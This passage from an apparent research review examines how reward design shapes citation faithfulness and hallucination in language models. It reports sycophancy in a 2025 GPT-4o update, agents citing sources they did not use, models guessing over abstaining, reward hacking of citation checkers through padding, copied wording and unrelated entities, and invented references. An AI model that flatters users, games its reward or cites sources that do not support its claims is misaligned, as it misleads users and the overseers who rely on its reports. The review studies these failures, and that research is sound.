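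The effect was much weaker outside the shopping conversations. *Machine Bullshit* reports that unverified claims, meaning confident assertions without evidence, rose by 55.6% in those conversations, but by only 9.4% in a broader set of advisory roles and 4.2% on political questions. Those figures depend on an AI judge and a rather vague category. The judge matched the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time, but the raters barely agreed with one another. On a separate set of hallucination tests in *RLHS*, the average score hardly changed, going from 0.44 to 0.43.

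The figures on product features are more reliable, because a table shows whether each claim is right. They show how much a small model's behavior can change when its reward comes from a customer who can't check its claims. They are less informative about a general assistant, whose training covers many tasks and usually includes some raters or automatic checks that can catch errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

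The clearest case from a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

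Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish separate tests of each change. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

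A small change in the balance between rewards can have a large effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. With weights of 1 for the main reward and 0.3 for the ratings, the candid reply leads by 0.4. If the main reward's weight is halved, the flattering reply leads by 0.1. At β = 0.1, and with a starting model that writes both equally often, this change cuts the share of candid replies from 98% to 27%.

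OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release the model, so the release decision was unlikely to correct problems that approval had introduced in training.

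This episode concerned flattery and agreement, not citations, and OpenAI did not report whether the model's sources supported its claims. The cause was also somewhat different, because a customer in the simulated shop couldn't see the product table, while a ChatGPT user could see the flattery and often liked it. Better access to evidence would not have changed those users' ratings much. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish ratings by ordinary users, as in this case, from the judgements of hired annotators that companies use in standard RLHF.

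The episode does show that a large developer, OpenAI, put users' approval directly into the reward and released the resulting model. OpenAI had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. After the episode, it said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when users preferred the new model.

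## Search agents rewarded only for correct answers

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one and rewards a match. Researchers use this method to train search agents, which decide what to look up, read the results and then answer. No human rates the text, so a preference for fluent writing can't affect the reward. If that preference were the only thing that damaged citations, this training shouldn't make them worse.

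### Planting a model's words in another passage

A faithful citation and a post-rationalised one can look identical, as in the Berlin example, so telling them apart takes an experiment. Wallat and colleagues based theirs on the idea that if a model cites a passage because it used that passage, adding a few stray words to a different passage shouldn't change the citation.

Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained specifically to give grounded answers. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it into another passage and ran the model again. If the model had judged that passage relevant but hadn't cited it, it now cited it 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for passages it had cited for something else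 and 12% for random ones.

Wallat and colleagues describe this as post-rationalisation in up to 57% of citations, but their test doesn't support that claim. The 57% is how often planted words attracted a citation, and it excludes the 30–37% of answers in which the original phrase didn't reappear. Command R+ could also cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the real source. Wallat and colleagues also ran no comparison without the planted words.

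### One base model and three agents

Khan and Bhuyan made the test stricter by requiring exactly one citation per sentence, so an altered passage had to displace the original source to be cited. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger passage was still in its input.

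They used this test to compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with about 7 billion parameters, with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it using RLVR. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search were all rewarded for correct final answers. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none of the rewards depended on citations. All four models share the same pretraining, so it can't explain a gap between them.

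Each model answered about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Three use Wikipedia, and the fourth, RAGTruth, uses other web text. For each question, all the models got the same five passages and were told to use only those and to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer.

A model might cite an altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the models cited the same passages without those words. In the main version of the test, this never happened, because the researchers planted words only in passages that the original answer had not cited for that claim, and the models always chose the most probable next word, so the same input produced the same output.

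The control matters more in another version, where they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The base model cited the altered passage for at least one sentence 79–90% of the time, but without planting the rate was 100%, because they had selected passages that the model cited. When they counted only citations for the planted claim, the rate was 11–20%.

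The table gives the results of the main version, as the percentage of claims whose citation moved to the altered passage.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan's summary figure of one in seven for Wikipedia fits Natural Questions and HAGRID. With QAMPARI included, the base model's rate is 12.9%, about one in eight. The rates on RAGTruth are much lower, possibly because of its web text or its longer answers, so a rate from one dataset doesn't describe a model in general.

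Training on correct answers did not reliably change any of this, with one exception. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four datasets, and its 3.0-point gap on RAGTruth was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). That gap was no longer significant when the researchers planted the words in unrelated passages instead. R-Search also declined fewer questions than the others, so some of its extra errors may come from questions the base model skipped.

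The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points, half the base model's rate on Natural Questions. RLVR is therefore unlikely to have fixed the problem, but the experiment could easily have missed a fall from 14% to 10%.

It also tested the agents under unfamiliar conditions, giving them five passages they hadn't chosen when they had learned to search repeatedly. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Khan and Bhuyan discarded every answer with a missing or extra citation, so they would not have noticed if training had made an agent leave citations out. They also didn't test a model before and after RLHF, so the results can't show whether human feedback is better or worse for faithfulness than RLVR.

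A moved citation doesn't prove that the model answered from memory, either. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then attached the wrong number because it chose the citation by matching words. Conversely, a model that answered from memory and then read the passages carefully to find a suitable source would pass the test. Khan and Bhuyan also note that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to use the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explains the citation.

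### Agents that retrieve evidence and ignore it

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) let an agent do its own searching and found that rewarding it for correct answers made its use of evidence worse. They trained the same Qwen model to answer medical exam questions. The agent can search clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and the abstracts of medical papers. It then writes a summary of the evidence, in which every claim should cite something it retrieved, and gives its answer.

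The researchers first trained the agent on 38,000 examples, which they had filtered for correct answers and well-supported claims. They then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 more questions, rewarding the agent only for correct final answers.

| | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.6% | 74.6% |
| Claims with no citation that supports them | 16.5% | 31.8% |
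| Overlap with the evidence physicians expected (out of 100) | 65.1 | 58.7 |
| Correct answers with irrelevant evidence | 61.3% | 69.4% |
| Correct answers with no evidence | 57.9% | 67.8% |

Accuracy rose by 5 points while the share of unsupported claims almost doubled. In a model twice the size, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 77.8% and the share of unsupported claims rose from 15.2% to 30.5%.

The second row, which Chen and colleagues call the fabrication rate, combines claims whose citations don't support them with claims that have no citation. It is roughly the opposite of citation recall, and doesn't mean that the agent invented a third of its sources. Chen and colleagues don't report the two kinds of claim separately, but between 72% and 98% of claims had a citation across all the models they tested, so missing citations could account for much of the 31.8%. Some of the citations were certainly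 bad, however. Two physicians checked 150 of this agent's cited claims and found 29.9% unsupported, though the sample deliberately included extra claims that an AI judge had rejected.

One example involves a man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had a heart attack two years earlier. The agent ran a single search and found a guideline that recommends metformin plus a drug with proven heart benefits. It correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin, and cited the guideline for the general advice. It then added, without a citation, that empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in major events, and the 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The agent got full reward because its final answer was right.

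The last two rows of the table report tests of whether the agent needed its evidence. The researchers replaced everything it retrieved with either results for a different question or a message that the search had found nothing. After reinforcement learning, irrelevant evidence lowered the agent's accuracy by only 5.2 points, compared with 16.6 points for another version whose reward also required supported claims.

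A small loss isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a good doctor would also ignore search results about the wrong patient. The condition with no evidence is more informative. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's accuracy by 9.9 points without evidence, but by only 4.9 points with the evidence it had retrieved. So most of what the agent learned seems to have been how to answer better from memory. These differences are approximate, because the figures with retrieved evidence appear to come from the full exams, whose results they match exactly, while the others come from a set of 800 questions.

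A developer looking only at the average score could easily have missed the fall in factual support. An AI judge scored the answers on five qualities. During reinforcement learning, factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82 out of 5, but correctness, relevance and consistency improved enough to raise the average from 3.42 to 3.65. In a separate set of patient consultations, the agent's accuracy score rose by 9.5 points but its safety score barely changed.

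Chen and colleagues also tested Search-R1, one of the agents in Khan and Bhuyan's comparison. It left 25.2% of its claims unsupported, compared with 17.7% for the ordinary Qwen model with retrieved passages. Search-R1 had no medical training, which may explain part of the gap. The two studies also measured different things. Khan and Bhuyan held the evidence constant and excluded answers with missing citations, whereas in Chen and colleagues' test, searching too little or making claims without a source would count against Search-R1.

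### How a reward for accuracy can discourage the use of evidence

A reward that doesn't depend on citations wouldn't obviously make them worse. Under the formula for the best policy, two answers with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. If supported and unsupported answers were right equally often, training on correctness would not change the balance between them, which is roughly what Khan and Bhuyan found for citations that move.

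Training favors memory if relying on it produces more correct answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model relies on memory for half of its answers and on retrieved pages for the other half. It is right 75% of the time from memory and 70% of the time from pages, and it can't tell in advance which answers will be right. The average rewards differ by 0.05, so at the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of relying on memory by exp(0.05/β), where β is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At β = 0.1, the share of answers from memory rises from 50% to 62%, and at β = 0.01 it passes 99%. Chen and colleagues set β even lower, at 0.001, although real training stops well short of the optimum.

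Memory works well for medical exams, where the agent scored 67.8% with no evidence. For questions about last week's news, reading pages would produce far more correct answers than memory, so the same reward would push a model towards reading them. But the model could still read the right page, answer correctly and cite the wrong source without losing any reward.

A model can therefore learn to neglect evidence without any human raters, as long as the reward has no term for evidence and the model can reach the answer another way. Unsupported citations in a recent search assistant don't by themselves show that human feedback caused them. Replacing raters with an automatic answer check also wouldn't solve the problem DeVilling describes. GopherCite's raters had to judge whether a quote supported the claim, so their feedback encouraged good citations more than these answer checks do.

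### Why scoring for accuracy rewards guessing

A check that marks answers only as right or wrong also never rewards a model for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of being right, that a correct answer earns 1 point, and that wrong answers and "I don't know" both earn nothing:

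expected score for guessing = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

expected score for declining = 0

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining if the guess has any chance of being right. Schulman's argument for reinforcement learning assumed such a penalty, and Kalai and colleagues give a general rule for setting it. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when a model's confidence exceeds t. A 75% threshold gives the 3-point penalty in the earlier example (the paper misprints it as 2). A 90% threshold gives a 9-point penalty, which lowers the expected score of the earlier guess, with its 20% chance of being right, to 0.2 − 0.8 × 9, or −7. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust its behaviour to each test.

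Few popular tests work this way. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, and nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with made-up details. A company that uses these scores to choose between versions of its model will tend to pick the one that guesses, even if the model's training never rewarded guessing directly.

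Search reduces the number of questions on which a model has to guess, but when a search fails, the model still has the same incentive to guess. A guess has no source, so in a cited answer the model must either leave the claim uncited or cite the page that looks closest, which doesn't support it.

Kalai and colleagues' argument is about which behaviour earns the highest score, but a model may not learn that behaviour in practice. If it always did, all three agents in Khan and Bhuyan's comparison should have declined fewer questions than their base model, but only R-Search did. ReSearch declined about as many, and Search-R1 declined considerably more on every dataset, though the unfamiliar format may have caused the increase.

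Some made-up answers originate earlier, in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should make up answers for at least about a fifth of birthdays. Raters and answer checks later influence whether the model guesses or declines to answer.

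### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same argument about scoring when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. The test's main score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but does not penalise declining to answer. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined.

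Leading models differ widely on this measure. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If each model hypothetically answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and gave no partial answers, Astra would get about 24 wrong and decline 16, while Argon would get one or two wrong and decline about 38.

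A model with a high rate can still answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, answered more correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It is also possible to keep the rate low while answering most questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and the highest overall score on the live ranking, 54. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and fewer than 5% incorrectly.

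The test shows that guessing and knowledge can change separately. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that when Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a new version in February 2026, the rate fell from 88% to 50% while accuracy stayed at about 53%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 41 to about 24 per 100 questions. The test doesn't involve citations, and it can't show which rewards produced the differences between models.

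## Putting citation quality into the reward

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can cite anything without lowering its reward. The obvious remedy is to reward good citations too. GopherCite did this by having raters judge whether each quote supported its claim. Later projects used language models instead, which can check thousands of citations cheaply. These checkers don't skip the sources as hurried raters do, but they make other mistakes, which the model in training may learn to exploit.

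### Separate rewards for content and citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to answer questions from five retrieved passages. The model first imitated cited answers from ChatGPT. The researchers then scored its own answers with three rewards:

- Correctness adds 0.2 for each expected fact in the answer and subtracts 0.2 for each missing one.
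- Citation recall adds 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages support and subtracts 0.2 for each other sentence.
- Citation precision adds 0.2 for each citation that helps to support its sentence and subtracts 0.2 for each one that doesn't.

A second model checks the citations by judging whether one text implies another. At each sentence, the model in training writes up to 16 possible continuations and keeps the eight drafts with the highest total scores. It then learns to imitate the best finished answer.

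Huang and colleagues repeated the training with only some of the rewards to see what each one contributes. They used three question sets: ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and have several right answers; QAMPARI, whose answers are lists; and ELI5.

| | All three rewards | Correctness only | Citations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA: expected answers found | 40.2% | 41.3% | 39.8% |
| ASQA: citation recall | 77.7% | 49.5% | 79.4% |
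| ASQA: citation precision | 75.0% | 67.5% | 75.7% |
| ASQA: length in tokens | 51 | 56 | 56 |
| QAMPARI: expected answers found | 17.5% | 23.1% | 12.6% |
| QAMPARI: citation recall | 20.6% | 16.0% | 20.3% |
| QAMPARI: length in tokens | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| ELI5: expected claims found | 11.9% | 13.6% | 11.2% |
| ELI5: citation recall | 61.3% | 41.1% | 62.9% |
| ELI5: length in tokens | 83 | 88 | 84 |

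With correctness as the only reward, answers got longer on all three datasets and citations got much worse. On ASQA, citation recall fell 28 points while correctness rose by about one point. On QAMPARI, the model found more of the right items, but the share of its listed items that were right fell from 20.7% to 18.1%, so part of the gain came from listing more candidates.

Rewarding only citations cut correct content by more than a quarter on QAMPARI, where answers are lists, and didn't improve citation quality there. On the other two sets, where answers are full sentences, correct content fell by less than a point.

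Scoring each sentence and citation separately also helped. The fully trained model's citation precision on ELI5 was 60.2% with separate scores, but 50.6% when Huang and colleagues added the three rewards into one number for the whole answer. An ordinary reward model also gives one score per answer, so it has the same limitation.

The training and the test used the same automatic checks, which could inflate the results. But on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the model hadn't trained on, the share of sentences supported by their citations also rose, from 51.3% to 66.1%. A separate measure of factual accuracy barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%.

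### A reward for declining to answer

A model that must always answer will sometimes have no page to cite. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) therefore added a reward for refusing when the supplied documents don't contain the answer. Their method, Ground-GRPO, builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

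The first stage uses 300 questions whose answers are in the documents. A statement containing an expected answer earns 0.5. It earns another 0.5 if its citation supports it and loses 0.5 if the citation doesn't. A correct statement with a bad citation therefore earns nothing, the same as a wrong statement.

The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of which the documents can't answer. On those, a refusal earns up to 1 point and an attempt earns nothing. On the others, an attempt earns 0.5 on top of the first-stage rewards, and a refusal earns nothing. (Both stages also give points for correct formatting.)

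Suppose a model estimates a probability p that the documents contain the answer, and predicts that it would give one correct, well-cited statement if they do. Attempting an answer then has an average reward of 1.5p and refusing has one of about 1 − p, so the model should attempt an answer when p is above 40%. If it predicts that its answer would be wrong even when the documents contain the right one, the threshold rises to 67%. The answer-only rewards in the previous section never made refusing worthwhile.

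The results varied a lot between models. The table gives scores on ExpertQA before and after training, for models that write out their reasoning first and for models that don't. The last three columns are scores out of 100.

| Model | Questions answered | Correctness | Refusals | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98% → 98% | 35 → 33 | 26 → 26 | 53 → 46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% → 29% | 37 → 30 | 26 → 71 | 54 → 83 |
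| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 100% | 36 → 19 | 34 → 24 | 48 → 48 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 82% → 69% | 39 → 34 | 42 → 53 | 41 → 52 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 83% → 53% | 40 → 40 | 44 → 61 | 43 → 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 98% → 45% | 33 → 38 | 27 → 64 | 23 → 39 |

All three reasoning models learned to refuse and to cite better. Two of the three other models kept answering everything, and their citations did not improve. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that a model already produces sometimes, so a model that rarely refuses gives it few refusals to reinforce.

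Correctness fell for five of the six models, though only slightly for the larger Qwen with reasoning. Sim and colleagues saw a similar loss, about 6 points on average, when they applied the method to models that had already learned from GPT-4's cited answers. They attribute the loss partly to the scoring, which requires exact string matches and so penalises small differences in wording. They also suspect that the strict reward made models cautious, so they gave only one or two safe answers when the documents contained more. In some cases the model found the evidence in its reasoning but then said in its final answer that there was none.

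### Checking every step of a search

Sim and colleagues didn't train a version on correctness alone, so their results don't isolate what the citation reward adds. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for search agents, using questions that take many steps to solve.

To invent an example, a question might ask which museum holds the best-known portrait by the painter who taught the architect of the Marrow Point lighthouse. A language model splits this into statements with blanks: someone designed the lighthouse, a painter taught that person, the painter made the portrait, and a museum holds it. A judge model then applies three tests to the agent's final response:

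1. The response must name whoever or whatever fills each blank.
2. The pages it cites must support the completed statement.
3. The statement must connect to the final answer through other supported statements.

Without the third test, an agent could earn credit for a well-documented painter and pupil who have nothing to do with the museum.

The reward for a response is

A × (0.7 + 0.3 × S)

where A is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. S is the share of statements that pass all three tests, divided by the best share among the agent's attempts at that question. If two attempts name the right museum, and one supports all four statements while the other supports two, they earn 1 and 0.85. A reward for the answer alone would treat them as equals.

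The table compares versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen agent. The accuracy figures allow it 128,000 tokens of context, twice the limit during reinforcement learning.

| | After SFT | Answer reward only | Answer and citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, average of four search tests | 37.6% | 37.0% | 43.0% |
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Statements supported, out of 10.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
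| Quality of long reports (out of 100) | 37.5 | 39.3 | 42.0 |
| Readability of long reports (out of 100) | 43.2 | 44.9 | 46.6 |

Rewarding only the answer made the agent cite fewer pages and support fewer statements, much as it did for the medical agent in the previous section. Accuracy rose from 29% to 36% within the training limit on search, but the gain disappeared when the limit was raised. Zhang and colleagues found that this agent tended to work from the last few clues in a question and skip the rest. The citation reward made the agent check more clues, which improved both its answers and its citations, and its reports became no harder to read.

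The citation reward helped only because it was limited to correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues also rewarded supported statements in wrong answers, a smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, one of the four tests, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. Early in training, most attempts at a question may be wrong, and a well-cited wrong answer then scores above the average for all the attempts. Raising the weight on citations from 0.3 to 0.5 also lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues likewise found that a model rewarded only for citations can lose correct content.

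Longer reports have no single answer to check, so Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, base half of the reward on criteria for a report's content. Citation quality makes up 20%, formatting 20% and use of the search tools 10%. Reinforcement learning raised their 8-billion-parameter model's citation precision on scientific questions from 83.9% to 91.5% and its citation recall from 61.4% to 72.2%. Its content score also rose, from 78.4 to 86.4. They didn't train a version without the citation reward, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from it.

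Their comparison with DR Tulu, whose reward also includes citation quality, suggests that a small citation term may not keep citation quality from falling as training continues. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, DR Tulu's content score rose from 84.8 to 89.6, while its citation recall fell from 76.1% to 73.7% and its precision from 90.6% to 88.6%.

### How accurate the checkers are

All these rewards depend on a model that can tell whether a page supports a claim. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight candidate models on a long report covering 25 topics, after altering about 60% of its cited claims. One altered claim, that the Taylor series is a finite sum, cites a calculus textbook. The cited page is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so it doesn't support the claim.

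Each judge gave 624 claim-citation pairs one verdict on relevance and another on factual support. Six language models proposed the reference verdicts, and a person then reviewed all 1,248 and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations that are accepted. A perfect score is 1.

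| Judge | Relevance | Factual support | Cost relative to the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.91 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.89 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.67 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 49 |

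GPT-5-mini judged relevance best, at about a twenty-third of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The differences between models in judging factual support were small enough to be due to chance.

The judges caught most altered claims, from about 86% of the subtlest changes to nearly all reversals of meaning. They were worse at recognising citations that did support the claim, wrongly rejecting between 18% and 47% of them. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the judges are too strict.

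However, models with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the supporting citations, and its F1 score implies that it accepted about 2% of the unsupported ones. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% and accepted about 14%. Because more than 80% of the pairs in this test were unsupported, GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 71 unsupported citations and rejected about 21 supporting ones, which doesn't fit the general conclusion about strictness.

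Suppose a citation earns 1 point if the judge accepts it and loses 1 if the judge rejects it. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, a supporting citation would earn 0.06 on average and an unsupported one would lose 0.95, so a model could score almost as well by leaving citations out. With GPT-5.4-mini, the averages are a gain of 0.63 and a loss of 0.72, which gives the model a much better reason to cite. Supporting citations score higher than unsupported ones under both judges, so random judging errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the model can learn the pattern during training and repeat it.

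Leung and colleagues used a single report and did not train a model on the verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against weaker and stronger checkers, but on medical and scientific tasks rather than citations. Performance peaked at step 200 with the weak checker but was still improving at the end of training with the stronger one. Even with the stronger checker, a panel of reference judges unanimously rejected 15–28% of the criteria that the checker had newly marked as satisfied. That checker was GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest judge in Leung and colleagues' test.

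A judge model is better at telling accurate reports from inaccurate ones when its criteria specify which facts to look for. Zhu and colleagues replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors and had the same judge score both versions. The judge failed to prefer the accurate version 13.2% of the time when the criteria came from a search based on the question, and 6.1% of the time when another model had written them from specific documents.

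### Which weaknesses models have exploited

A model could earn a citation reward by citing sources for trivial claims. Under Huang and colleagues' scheme, a sentence with one good citation earns 0.4 even if it contains none of the expected facts. The version trained only on the citation reward wrote longer answers on ASQA without including more of the information the questions asked for. This is consistent with padding, but nobody checked whether the extra text was trivial.

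Zhang and colleagues use a judge that pools all the cited pages before looking for support, so citing an extra page rarely lowers the score. To limit excess citations, they count at most 20 pages. Their agent cited about four on average, so it doesn't seem to have padded its citations. Penalising unnecessary citations doesn't remove them all. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 answers from their best model, and the percentages they report imply 19 citation errors. Six were irrelevant or unnecessary citations, even though the reward had penalised these.

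A model can reliably pass a check on whether a source supports its answer by copying the source's wording, but the copied text may not address the question, a problem also seen in Bing Chat. Huang and colleagues noticed that their model's answers stayed closer to the passages after training. DR Tulu's changing criteria penalise copied text.

Agents exploited the reward most clearly when Zhang and colleagues removed the test that connects each statement to the final answer. The agents learned to find people and places that fitted individual statements but were unrelated to the answer, and accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

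### Invented references

A model that writes references from memory can cite works that don't exist. Search can prevent this. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that identifies the paper a passage should cite, and the system accepts only papers the model has retrieved from the Semantic Scholar index. Many people still ask for references from chat models that have no such restriction.

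Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured the result in 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Typing errors and obscure sources have always made some of these searches fail, so they used the failure rate before late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess.

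By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central's journal articles and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science papers. If those trends continued through December, the four collections in the study gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors had accepted references from a model without checking them all.

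Moderators and reviewers usually miss invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those sent to arXiv pass moderation, and that 85% of those in a sample of biology preprints were still there after journal publication. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that such references tend to be specific to the topic, correctly formatted and attributed to real researchers.

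These figures don't show whether training on human feedback is the cause. Naboulsi (2026) addressed this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* by testing 12 open models from three families at four stages of training. The main measure was the share of answers with at least one citation that was invented or didn't support its claim. For questions about obscure but real works, that share rose from 4.8% for pretrained models to 56.7% for models at the final stage.

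Most of the rise came with SFT, before any preference training, and the rates then levelled off. Pretrained models also seldom cited anything, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. Preference training did raise the number of citations per answer by 53–75%, depending on the model family.

Asking for citations raised the rate of bad citations in trained models from 34% to 74%, and much of that increase remained after comparison with prompts that only asked for a longer answer. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about which works existed. It scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. Feedback from people who count sources without opening them could therefore encourage models to invent sources. But the models may have been following an instruction to cite, and Naboulsi concludes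 that the role of the reward remains unproven.

### Rewarding references that exist

Whether a reference exists is much easier to check than whether it supports a claim. Rushank Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford student project, used this as a reward. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered medical questions from memory, and a program looked up its references in the databases CrossRef and OpenAlex. The reward was

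(real references − 2 × invented references) / all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

and an answer with no references scored −1.

The share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% on 40 test questions, and the number of real ones rose from 168 to 287. The share of answers in which every reference was invented fell from 39% to 28%. The model also stopped attaching a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a paper, to most of its references. The improvement peaked halfway through training, and Goyal picked the best version using the same 40 questions, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. A 70-billion-parameter Llama without this training invented a smaller share of its references, 68.5%.

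Goyal looked for signs of gaming, such as reusing the same references across questions, and found none. Part of the evidence was that high-scoring answers cited about as many works as the rest, but only about four of the 160 answers scored above zero. The penalty of −1 for citing nothing was also too small to work as intended. If a share v of the references is real, the main part of the reward is 3v − 2, which is below −1 whenever v is under a third. The trained model averaged −1.31, so it would have scored better by leaving out its references, though it apparently did not learn to do so.

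Training also made some citations less relevant. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study with a title on exactly that subject. After training, it cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Famous papers are easier to recall correctly, and the reward gave no credit for relevance.

A real, relevant source may not support the claim it is cited for. The passages supplied to Huang and colleagues' model were all real, but 12 of the 19 citation errors in its answers came from misreading the passages or combining them wrongly. A database lookup would have missed those errors because the sources exist.
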